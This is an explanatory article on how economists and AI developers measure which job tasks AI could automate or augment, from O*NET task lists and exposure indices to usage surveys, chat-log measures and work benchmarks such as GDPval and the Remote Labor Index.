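# Whether AI could replace the workers in a given job category, and what task-level studies of automation show

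## What it means for AI to replace the workers in a job

People who wonder about artificial intelligence (AI) and work usually have one job in mind, often their own. They want to know whether AI could do the work of, say, a bookkeeper, a translator or an insurance company's phone agent, and whether anyone would still pay a person to do it. Machines took over parts of factory work long ago and parts of office work more recently. Generative AI, which produces new text, code and images, can also do some work that used to require a long education. Economists mostly study this by splitting a job into tasks and asking what a machine can do with each one.

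The word "replace" causes trouble before that work even starts, because people use it for at least six outcomes:

- AI does some of the tasks in the job, and people go on doing the rest.
- AI does all of the tasks.
- Employers need fewer people, so they cut staff or leave posts empty.
- Employers keep their experienced staff but stop hiring beginners.
- The occupation disappears, and nobody hires for it any more.
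- The job survives but pays less, for instance because AI now does the part that required rare expertise.

A test of an AI system can establish which tasks it does, but not how many people an employer will then keep or at what pay. US bank tellers are the usual example. Banks installed cash machines in the 1970s and 1980s, and the machines took over much of the work of handing out money. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), the number of bank branches grew as the machines spread, and total employment of tellers rose. Tellers spent less time on cash and more explaining financial services. Their numbers fell later, as banking moved online. Whether machines were replacing tellers in 1985 therefore depends on whether "replacing" refers to the task or to the number of people employed.

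### Occupations, jobs and tasks

In official statistics, an occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as customer service representative. A job is one person's position with one employer, so a large occupation contains many different jobs. A task is a unit of work within a job that yields a result, such as answering a billing question. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes tasks from skills, which are the capabilities a worker brings to them. This distinction is useful with AI because a system that passes an accounting exam has demonstrated something like a skill, but may still be unable to perform a task such as closing a particular company's books at the end of the month.

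Automation means that AI does a task and no person edits the result. Augmentation means that a person still does the task, with help from AI. The same chatbot can augment an employee who corrects its draft replies before sending them, or automate the task if the replies go out unread. The task is still automated if a supervisor later reads a sample of the sent replies, because that review is a separate task.

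Neither definition includes the number of workers. Augmentation can eliminate jobs if each employee handles twice as many customers and the number of customers stays the same. Automating a minor task may not eliminate any jobs.

### O*NET and its task lists

Most researchers who split occupations into tasks take their task lists from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data, so most of this research shares the database's gaps.

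Version 30.2 of O*NET covers 923 occupations, and its *Task Statements* file has 18,796 entries, about 20 per occupation. (The current version, 31.0, has 18,838.) Each entry is a single line of text describing a task in one occupation, so the total counts pairs of an occupation and a task. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) quotes two of the 15 entries for people who sell services: "Negotiate prices or terms of sales or service agreements" and "Maintain customer records using automated systems".

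The US Department of Labor collects this information through questionnaires, covering roughly 200 occupations a year and surveying workers at a random sample of businesses. Where workers are hard to find, O*NET recruits experts who have worked in the occupation, or trained or supervised others in it, for at least five years. The survey team aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation and may stop recruiting once it expects to receive 15. Respondents rate the tasks, and a task counts as "core" if it reaches at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on a five-point scale of importance. All other tasks are "supplemental". Respondents can also write in tasks missing from the list. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts use these suggestions to develop new tasks, which respondents rate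 in later surveys. At 200 occupations a year, a full round takes more than four years, so some of the current lists probably predate the chatbots that appeared in late 2022.

Besides being old, the task lists name pieces of work but leave out most of what a person has to know to do them. The entry "Negotiate prices", for example, doesn't describe how a good salesperson senses that a customer is about to walk away. The lists also don't record how tasks depend on each other, such as which one has to wait for another, or which small error in the morning ruins the afternoon's work. Putka and colleagues point out that most studies score tasks separately and add up the scores, which loses these links.

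They also note that a list of tasks omits much of what makes someone good at a job, such as helping colleagues. They expect AI to affect this kind of behaviour far less than it affects the listed tasks. If they are right, studies built on these lists may overstate how much of a job AI can do. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

O*NET also uses the same task list for people whose work differs but who share a job title, such as customer service representatives at an airline and at a hospital. It designs its surveys to tell occupations apart, not to capture every difference between jobs in different industries, and fifteen or twenty respondents would be too few to capture them all.

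### The origin of the task-based view

Unwritten knowledge was already central when economists began to analyse computers in terms of tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) started from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark, "We can know more than we can tell." Programmers can only write down rules that somebody can state, so the paper calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. It calls a task "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque.

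They expressed the idea in a small model of production:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are added together inside the bracket, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour. The bracket and nonroutine labour are multiplied, so an extra hour of nonroutine work becomes more valuable when more routine work gets done, whether by people or computers. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, pay for routine tasks falls along with the price of computing, and workers move towards nonroutine tasks.

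The three economists tested this on US data from 1960 to 1998, combining official occupation descriptions with census and survey records of who worked in each occupation. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analysis and communication, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The shifts they found for the 1960s, before most of that computerisation, were small and insignificant. By their estimate, the model accounts for 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which a study that only counted the people in each occupation would have missed.

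The old assumption that machines can do only routine tasks no longer holds. Generative AI works from examples rather than instructions, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so it can take on tasks whose rules nobody has written down. Analyzing jobs task by task still works well enough despite this change.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the approach its later form in a 2019 paper, which the economist Joshua Gans summarises in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. In their framework, technology changes who or what performs each task. They call it displacement when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement when innovation creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. Higher productivity may also raise demand for the product. The effect on workers depends on which of these forces is stronger, and the framework does not assume the answer in advance.

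Reinstatement may do little to help the workers in a single occupation. The new tasks may arise in another industry or city, and they often go to people other than those who lost the old work. An economy can therefore keep everyone employed while one occupation disappears.

### Frey and Osborne's 47% and the later figure of 9%

Estimates of how much employment is at risk from automation depend heavily on whether a study rates whole occupations or the individual jobs within them. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) rated occupations and estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computerisation, a widely cited figure. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) rated individual jobs and put the US share at 9%.

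For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do the job and 0 if not. An occupation got a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about. Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET scores for job requirements they expected to remain difficult for machines, covering dexterity and cramped workspaces, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, and social abilities such as persuasion, negotiation and caring for others. A statistical classifier learned how the nine scores related to the 70 labels and calculated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a high probability.

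Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz and colleagues built on their approach but dropped the assumption that whole occupations are automated together. They used a survey that asks individual workers what they do on the job, covering adults in 21 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable on average, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. They attribute their lower estimate to the fact that even in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk, workers also do things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

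Part of the gap comes from how workers are counted. Suppose an occupation of 100 people is given a 75% probability of automation, and anything above 70% counts as high risk. All 100 people are then counted as high risk. If each person is rated separately, perhaps 30 who do almost nothing except paperwork stay above 70%, while the other 70, who also see clients, fall just below it. The count drops from 100 to 30 with no change in the technology.

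A later OECD study, also based on the survey of individual workers, shows the same sensitivity to the choice of cutoff. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) reports its result for 32 countries: 14% of jobs had at least a 70% chance of being automatable, and another 32% fell into the next category down. Together, the two groups make up 46% of jobs, close to Frey and Osborne's 47%, though this is partly a coincidence because the countries and methods differ. Neither the 14% nor the 47% figure alone shows how much the result depends on the cutoff.

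Arntz and colleagues have the better case on measurement, because people with the same job title do different work and a method that ignores this will produce errors. But their lower figure assumes that a hard-to-automate task protects the worker who does it. Employers can sometimes drop such a task or design around it. Autor and colleagues observed that cash machines took over many of a teller's functions although they could not verify signatures or make polite conversation. Frey and Osborne describe a warehouse where robots located themselves using bar-code stickers on the floor, so nobody had to solve the problem of robot vision first.

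Both figures describe what technology could do, and Arntz and colleagues warn against reading either as a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly, partly for legal and economic reasons. Workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

As of December 2026, thirteen years of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" have passed. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) concluded that the AI tools of the 2010s had not had the widespread effects on employment that people feared. This is evidence against the 47% figure as a prediction of unemployment, but weaker evidence against the estimate itself, which concerned whether automation was feasible.

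Frey and Osborne's list of tasks that are hard to automate has held up less well. They thought it unlikely that computers would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, and they cited programs' failure to pass for human in typed conversation as evidence that social tasks are hard to automate. Generative AI now writes prose and code, and ratings of which tasks it could speed up tend to be highest in well-paid occupations.

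AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without handing each step back to a person, have reopened the debate over whether to study automation by task or by occupation. Gupta, who works at the software company BigCommerce, and Kumar, at the University at Buffalo, object that task-based studies assume machines take over one task at a time while the occupation survives with the remaining tasks. They give a hypothetical case in which agents close a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer catches the remaining errors of fifty agents. They argue that an employer would then abolish the bookkeeper role and keep a small team for the exceptions, rather than keep every bookkeeper for the remaining 20% of the work.

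The bookkeeping example is hypothetical, and their scores rest partly on searching O*NET entries for words such as "negotiate", which misses personal contact described in other terms. Still, the example shows a gap in the reasoning behind the 9%. Even if every job includes a task that is hard to automate, that protects every worker only if each of them must keep doing their own share of it, and an employer may be able to give all of that work to a few people.

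## Which tasks AI could speed up, and which ones workers use it for

Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought machines could do every task in it. The most widely used ratings of generative AI use a less demanding test, which raters apply to one task at a time. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as "exposed" if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would let a worker finish it in half the time or less at equal quality.

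A task that takes an hour is exposed if AI could cut it to 30 minutes, but not if AI could only cut it to 35. If AI could do the whole task in seconds, the rating is the same as at 30 minutes, so exposure intentionally doesn't separate automation from augmentation. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the ratings. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the result would not notice or care that AI had helped.

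The raters sorted tasks into four classes:

- E0, no exposure: AI can't halve the time, or the quality drops. Repairing equipment belongs here, and so does work that requires a lot of contact in person.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time, as with translating a text or editing it to a specification.
- E2, exposure through further software: a chatbot alone is not enough, but someone could build software on top of it that would halve the time. One example is a program that suggests replies to customer service agents while they talk to customers.
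- E3, exposure through vision: the saving depends on AI that also handles images, for instance to read scanned pages.

Some of the sample answers given to the raters are generous. "Negotiate purchases or contracts" is rated E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its position and a language model could resolve the dispute. Prescribing allergy medication is also rated E2, although according to the explanation a person still has to make the final decision. So a task can count as exposed even if nobody would let AI do it alone.

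The instructions also describe a 2023 system, which could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year. Summarising a long report was rated E2 because of the word limit, but a chatbot can now do it without extra software. Economists were still using the ratings in 2026, although *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes them as a measure of what a language model could feasibly do in early 2023.

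### From task ratings to an occupation's score

To score an occupation, researchers turn the classes into numbers and average them. In the version that weights tasks by working time, the formula is:

exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × task score)

A task scores 1 if it is rated E1, 0 if it is rated E0, and a weight δ between 0 and 1 if it is rated E2 or E3. The weight is the credit a task gets for a time saving that depends on additional software or vision.

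If workers in an occupation spend 50% of their time on E1 tasks, 30% on E2 tasks and 20% on E0 tasks, its exposure is 0.50 + 0.30δ, or 0.50 if δ is 0, 0.65 if δ is 0.5, and 0.80 if δ is 1. If AI exactly halved the time on the E1 tasks and nobody built the software for the E2 tasks, workers would save a quarter of their week, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job.

Eloundou and colleagues reported results for all three weights, though they counted O*NET's core tasks double instead of using time shares. About 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed with a weight of 0, 19% with a weight of one half, and up to 49% with a weight of 1. The 19% figure became one of the paper's headline results, and one half became the usual weight.

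The four researchers collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Three of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the hired raters had experience reviewing its models' output but mostly lacked experience in the occupations they were rating. People and GPT-4 chose the same class about 66% of the time. On whether a task was E1 or not, they agreed on 81% of tasks, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Both rated most tasks as not E1, so they could agree on those while choosing different tasks as directly exposed.

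### How the weight decides who counts as exposed

In November 2026, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had seven AI models rate all 18,796 O*NET entries again to find out how much such choices matter. The models came from six developers and were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) kept the 50% test but updated the system the models were asked to imagine. That system can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, but it has no custom connection to a company's internal systems.

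Each model rated the tasks twice. In one run it received only the task, the occupation and the rubric. In the other it also received what the researchers call context. This included up to five passages from a collection of 53,526 news articles and research abstracts, six O*NET ratings of working conditions (such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion), and an instruction to split the task into two to five parts. The model then had to base its label on the part that takes the most time, so that brief paperwork couldn't make an otherwise physical task count as exposed.

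The researchers also combined the seven sets of scores in two ways. One was a plain average. The other, which they call calibration, gave each model a weight so that the combined score came as close as possible to records of what people do with Claude, the AI made by the company Anthropic. Crossing the two choices gives four versions of the index. With δ at one half, this is how many US workers each version places in occupations with a score above 0.5:

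| | Plain average | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 million (52.8%) | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| With context | 39.0 million (29.9%) | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

GPT-4's ratings from 2023 give 36.2 million, or 27.7%. The four new figures come from the same models, task list and 50% test, but the highest is more than twice the lowest.

The weight δ has an even larger effect. The next table shows the same count, in millions of workers, for different weights:

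| Weight δ for E2 and E3 | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings with context, plain average | New ratings with context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Compared with the old ratings, the new ones show more workers exposed if you count only direct exposure, but fewer if you give full credit for software that doesn't exist yet. Six of the seven newer models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. However, GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the newer models, given context, put between 12% and 24% there.

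Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on what the index is for. That is true of a score with no date attached. For a score tied to a particular year, however, evidence on how often firms build and install such software is relevant. A weight near 0 makes sense for next month, and a higher one for the next decade.

The count also depends heavily on context. Adding context lowered the scores but didn't improve the ranking of tasks. The researchers tested the ranking by checking whether tasks people use Claude for score higher than tasks they don't use it for. Given one random task of each kind, GPT-4's ratings order them correctly about 77% of the time and the new ratings 79% to 82%, compared with 50% by chance. The calibrated version with context, at 79%, was not significantly better than GPT-4.

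The calibration favours whichever model gives the lowest scores, because only 7.6% of the matched tasks show any Claude use. Qwen3 alone received half of the total weight. Calibration also shifts exposure towards the highly paid office workers who make up much of Claude's user base. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the 2023 ratings put 4.7% in occupations that score above 0.5, while the calibrated version with context puts only 0.5% there. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

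The figures for individual occupations can change a lot. Under the calibrated version with context, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21. Anyone who looks up an occupation in one index should expect differences this large in another.

### Ratings that rest on a model's own beliefs

In 2023, GPT-4 labelled tasks from what it had learned in training, without being given evidence about how AI performs on them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, May 2026) argues that researchers should not accept such labels as measurements. It calls for reproducible ratings that rest on outside evidence and include the reasoning behind them, and for researchers to redo the ratings as AI changes.

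The study's strongest evidence comes from varying the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's output. Raising it from 0 to 1, with the same task and prompt, changed more than 20% of the labels, so labels produced this way are a poor basis for telling people whether their occupation is exposed. When the model also received news articles, research abstracts and O*NET's descriptions of working conditions, fewer than 1.6% changed.

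Consistent labels can still be wrong. Mouchel and colleagues reported that when adding evidence changed a label, AI judges and human annotators preferred the version with evidence in over 72% of cases. But in their November paper, they don't count similar side-by-side comparisons as evidence, because they had selected the items, and they find that context mainly shifts the level of the scores. News about AI also covers office work much better than physical work and tends to be promotional. The objection to ratings made without evidence is convincing, but there is more evidence that the proposed replacement is consistent than that it is accurate. Both research groups identify ratings by people who know the occupation as a missing check.

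Different exposure indices tend to agree with each other, but much of that agreement comes from separating physical tasks from other tasks. The scores are much worse at ranking the tasks within a desk job such as accounting. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses AI models to rate how far AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The resulting occupation scores correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with the standard 2023 scores, but the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when physical tasks are removed. Some of the drop is expected, since the two indices measure different things and the remaining tasks are more alike. But Mouchel and colleagues found a similar weakness in their test against Claude use. Among tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as exposed, its ratings put a random pair in the right order only 54% of the time.

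### Anthropic's measure of observed use

Records of what people do with AI avoid the guesswork about what it could do, at least in part. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure that they call "observed exposure". It draws on conversations with Claude and on traffic through the company's API, the connection by which other firms build Claude into their own software. An AI system matches this activity to O*NET tasks. The score for each task then depends on three conditions:

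1. The task must show at least 100 instances of work-related use, or about 0.0025% of the traffic. Below that it scores 0.
2. The task must have a score of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Otherwise it scores 0, however much people use Claude for it.
3. A task that meets both conditions gets full weight if all of its use is automated, half weight if all of it is augmentation, and something in between if the use is mixed.

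The occupation's score is again an average weighted by working time. The occupation from before had an exposure of 0.65. Suppose its workers use Claude for all the E1 tasks but always go back and forth with it, each E2 task turns up 99 times, and people use Claude every day to plan the E0 tasks. The score is 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the E2 tasks miss the threshold and the E0 tasks don't qualify.

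Anthropic reports large gaps between this measure and the 2023 ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could speed up 94% of tasks according to the ratings, while Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero, such as cooking and lifeguarding.

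Massenkoff and McCrory expect the gap to narrow as use grows, but part of it comes from their method. The score counts augmentation at half weight, which lowers it even where everyone uses AI. The usage data also come from Claude, so they miss work done with other products, such as a lawyer's use of a specialised legal service. The 33% is therefore a low estimate of how much computing work people do with any AI.

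The second condition causes a different problem because it builds the old ratings into the new measure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that a score based partly on theoretical exposure can't serve as independent evidence of adoption. Anthropic offers one check on the ratings that avoids this problem. In four earlier reports, 97% of the Claude use it observed was for tasks rated as feasible. This gives the ratings some support, but less than the figure suggests, because most unexposed tasks are physical, such as cleaning a machine, and can't be given to a chatbot.

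### Asking workers what they use AI for

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they use generative AI for. They surveyed US adults aged 18 to 64 online, with about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and obtained usable answers from nearly 14,000 workers. O*NET lists thousands of tasks, too many for a questionnaire, so they identified each person's occupation and showed the ten activities that O*NET's ratings imply are most important in it. Respondents ticked the activities they do, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly use generative AI.

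By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues describe this use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use it, but only about one occupation in six has a rate above 70%. The highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

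Across occupations, the 2023 exposure score explains about 5% of the variation in AI use if E2 tasks get no weight, 40% with a weight of one half, and 50% with full weight. The best of the six scores tested, a 2021 index based on the abilities each occupation requires, explains 53%. These results bear on the supposedly unanswerable question of δ. By 2026, of the three versions of the 2023 score, the one that gave full credit for future software best predicted which occupations used AI. This suggests that vendors had built some of that software or that chatbots could by then do the tasks without it. The records of Claude use don't confirm this. Mouchel and colleagues found that in those records the 2023 ratings fit best with a weight of one half, and their own ratings with a weight of 0 or a quarter.

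Exposure scores do much worse at predicting whether a given person uses AI. Occupation as a whole explains less than 18% of the variation between workers, and the two best scores explain 8% to 9%. For single tasks, the task itself explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises that to 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference. Bick and colleagues suspect that people learn from experience. Users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than recent starters in the same occupation. Early starters may simply be keener, so the researchers also compared people whose other tasks suit AI with people whose other tasks don't, and again found that using AI for some tasks goes with using it for others.

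Office support jobs show the largest shortfalls. Based on exposure scores, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but 16.8% do. For receptionists, the figures are 54% and 7.6%. Bick and colleagues suggest confidentiality rules, standardised procedures and a lack of incentive as possible reasons, though the survey had no question about this. Special education teachers use AI more than predicted (70.9% against 38.6%), as do construction equipment operators (60.7% against 19.5%). The surprising figures may be unreliable, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and a sample that small has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points in either direction.

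The survey asks employed people whether they use AI for their tasks, so it measures augmentation better than replacement. If a company's chatbot answers customers by itself, no employee reports using AI. Only 30.1% of customer service representatives use AI, about half the rate predicted from exposure, yet Anthropic ranks them second among all occupations because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Both findings can be right, because AI may be doing these tasks in place of the representatives. Respondents may also overlook AI features built into ordinary software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

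### Why records of chats misclassify work

The survey and the chat records differ on which tasks people use AI for most, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. Bick and colleagues found that their survey results had a correlation of 0.11 with OpenAI's records, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The companies' records also differ from each other, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

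Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A task's share of all chats is proportional to

(how common the task is) × (share of workers who use AI for it) × (chats needed each time)

If debugging a program takes ten chats and translating a letter takes one, debugging will appear ten times as often in chat logs, even if both tasks are equally common and the same number of people use AI for each. To estimate the share of workers who use AI for a task, a researcher also needs data from outside the logs on how common the task is and how many chats it takes.

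The larger problem is that the software that sorts chats into tasks has no information about the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a research project, the matching O*NET activity for professors is "Research topics in area of expertise". Working from the text alone, a classifier will probably choose "Analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on the professors' list. The same thing happens with editing. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose lists include it. Other workers edit as part of another task, such as writing a legal brief. As a result, ten broad tasks account for between 46% and 61% of use in the chat records, compared with 22% in the survey.

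Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chat records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate. Their comparison used Anthropic's data from March 2025, which left out employer accounts, so it doesn't test the newer measure directly. The classification problem still applies wherever the user's occupation is unknown. It should be smaller for API traffic from a company that uses Claude for a single purpose, such as answering billing questions. For now, chat records show more reliably what kind of activity people use AI for (writing, coding, looking things up) than which occupation the work belongs to.

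### Tasks that workers used to hand to colleagues

Neither source shows whether AI took the work from anyone. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a poll on this question. The research group and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 about ten common kinds of office work. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents and maintaining records.

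This is closer to evidence of replacement than anything in the exposure scores, because someone used to do that work and no longer does. But it falls well short of showing that jobs disappeared, since a person who no longer asks a colleague for a monthly chart counts as much as one who has dropped a full-time contractor. The colleague may also have plenty of other work.

The poll also shows that AI rarely does a task from start to finish. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% say it does most or all of the work. For the other nine tasks, that share is below 7%. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They used only 6% entirely unchanged. Only those outputs could meet a strict definition of automation, and in some of those cases a person did the rest of the task. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where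 AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Like the survey by Bick and colleagues, the poll could only reach employed people, so it misses contractors who lost all their work to AI.

### An exposed task that nobody uses AI for

The O*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has the full score of 1 in the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. Massenkoff and McCrory still consider the rating correct because a language model could in principle speed the task up.

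The two scores don't contradict each other, but neither helps a medical assistant much in judging where the job is heading. The zero could reflect a legal requirement that a clinician approve each refill, or privacy rules that keep patient records out of general chatbots. Clinics could also be using AI for refills through specialised software that never sends anything to Anthropic. If a rule is the obstacle, use could jump as soon as it changes, but if clinics already use another product, the change has happened and the records don't include it. In Bick and colleagues' survey, where respondents could report any company's AI, only 4.9% of those who prescribe treatments or devices use AI for it, against a predicted 25.5%. This makes it somewhat less likely that the work has moved to a different AI product.

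The task also combines a decision for which someone is responsible ("authorize") with work that is mostly paperwork ("provide information"). AI might eliminate almost all the paperwork, cutting the total time by more than half, while a person still makes every decision. For an assessment of a real job, it would be better to split the entry in two and rate each part.

### A heavily used task that a person always finishes

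In the reverse case, every worker uses AI for a task and corrects the results. The task has a usage rate of 100% in a survey and may well have an exposure score of 1, but AI automates none of it. Anthropic's method gives it 0.5 because all of the use is augmentation. An occupation made up entirely of such tasks would show 50% coverage, the same as one in which AI does half the work alone and none of the rest. Employers could immediately stop assigning people the half that AI does alone, but where workers correct everything, employers could only hope that each person gets more done.

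Software work comes closest to this among the tasks in the surveys. Bick and colleagues found that 59.5% of the people who design integrated computer systems use AI for it, and Epoch AI's figures of 57% and 10% show that few of them hand over most of the task. Anthropic reports 75% coverage for programmers. Augmentation alone would cap that score at 50%, so some of the use must be automated. But the record of that use ends when Claude delivers its output, so the score doesn't reflect any time a programmer then spends rewriting the code.

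## Testing models on real work tasks

Ratings of exposure and records of use both leave out how good the AI's work is. To find that out, someone has to give a model the task and judge the result. Several groups have done this for office and freelance work, and their success rates run from zero to more than 70%. Much of that spread comes from four choices, which anyone testing AI on a particular job would also have to make:

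- Which tasks to use. The best source is work that somebody recently did for an employer or client, including the awkward parts. Tasks chosen because a computer can grade them are usually tidier than the job.
- What to give the model. A worker has files, software, earlier examples and some knowledge of what the boss likes. A model that gets less than this may fail for lack of information, and one that gets everything neatly packed into a single page has an easier task than the worker did.
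- What counts as success. "A manager would send this out unedited" and "this is a helpful draft" can differ by tens of percentage points, so the standard has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results.
- Who judges. People who do the job notice things that others miss, and they judge more fairly if they don't know which results came from AI. Automatic checks catch only what somebody thought to check, which is why software maintainers reject some AI-written code that passes every test.

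A test with few attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, its long-run success rate could be anywhere from just under 50% to about 85%.

### Office documents and freelance projects

In two of the best-known tests, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The two standards are nearly the same, but in early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met GDPval's on 71% of tasks and the index's on 2.5% of projects.

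To build GDPval, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, which take a professional seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a few of them. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following international health standards. In another, a service representative at a government agency must answer an email about a retirement savings plan. The model gets the instructions and any files, then produces one result without further contact. An expert compares this result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

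In their February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score, 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. They suspected that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would do better. Today's models are much stronger. However, OpenAI's September announcement of its next generation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on other work tests but none for GDPval.

The 74% comes from comparing the AI's work with a human's, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks the AI did acceptably. The AI could lose with an acceptable quote if the human's was excellent, or win with a poor one if the human's was worse. The results also depend partly on the graders' taste. According to notes by the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time.

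The Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. According to Epoch AI, the projects span 23 fields and over 6,000 hours of work. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Judges must be able to assess each result by looking or listening, so the index leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. In one project, the worker receives photographs of a set of earbuds and must produce a 3D model and five product animations.

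In the first results from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), published in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 third at 6.3%, a gap of only five projects.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly different score, 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The 15.8% score matches 38 successes out of 240 projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July.

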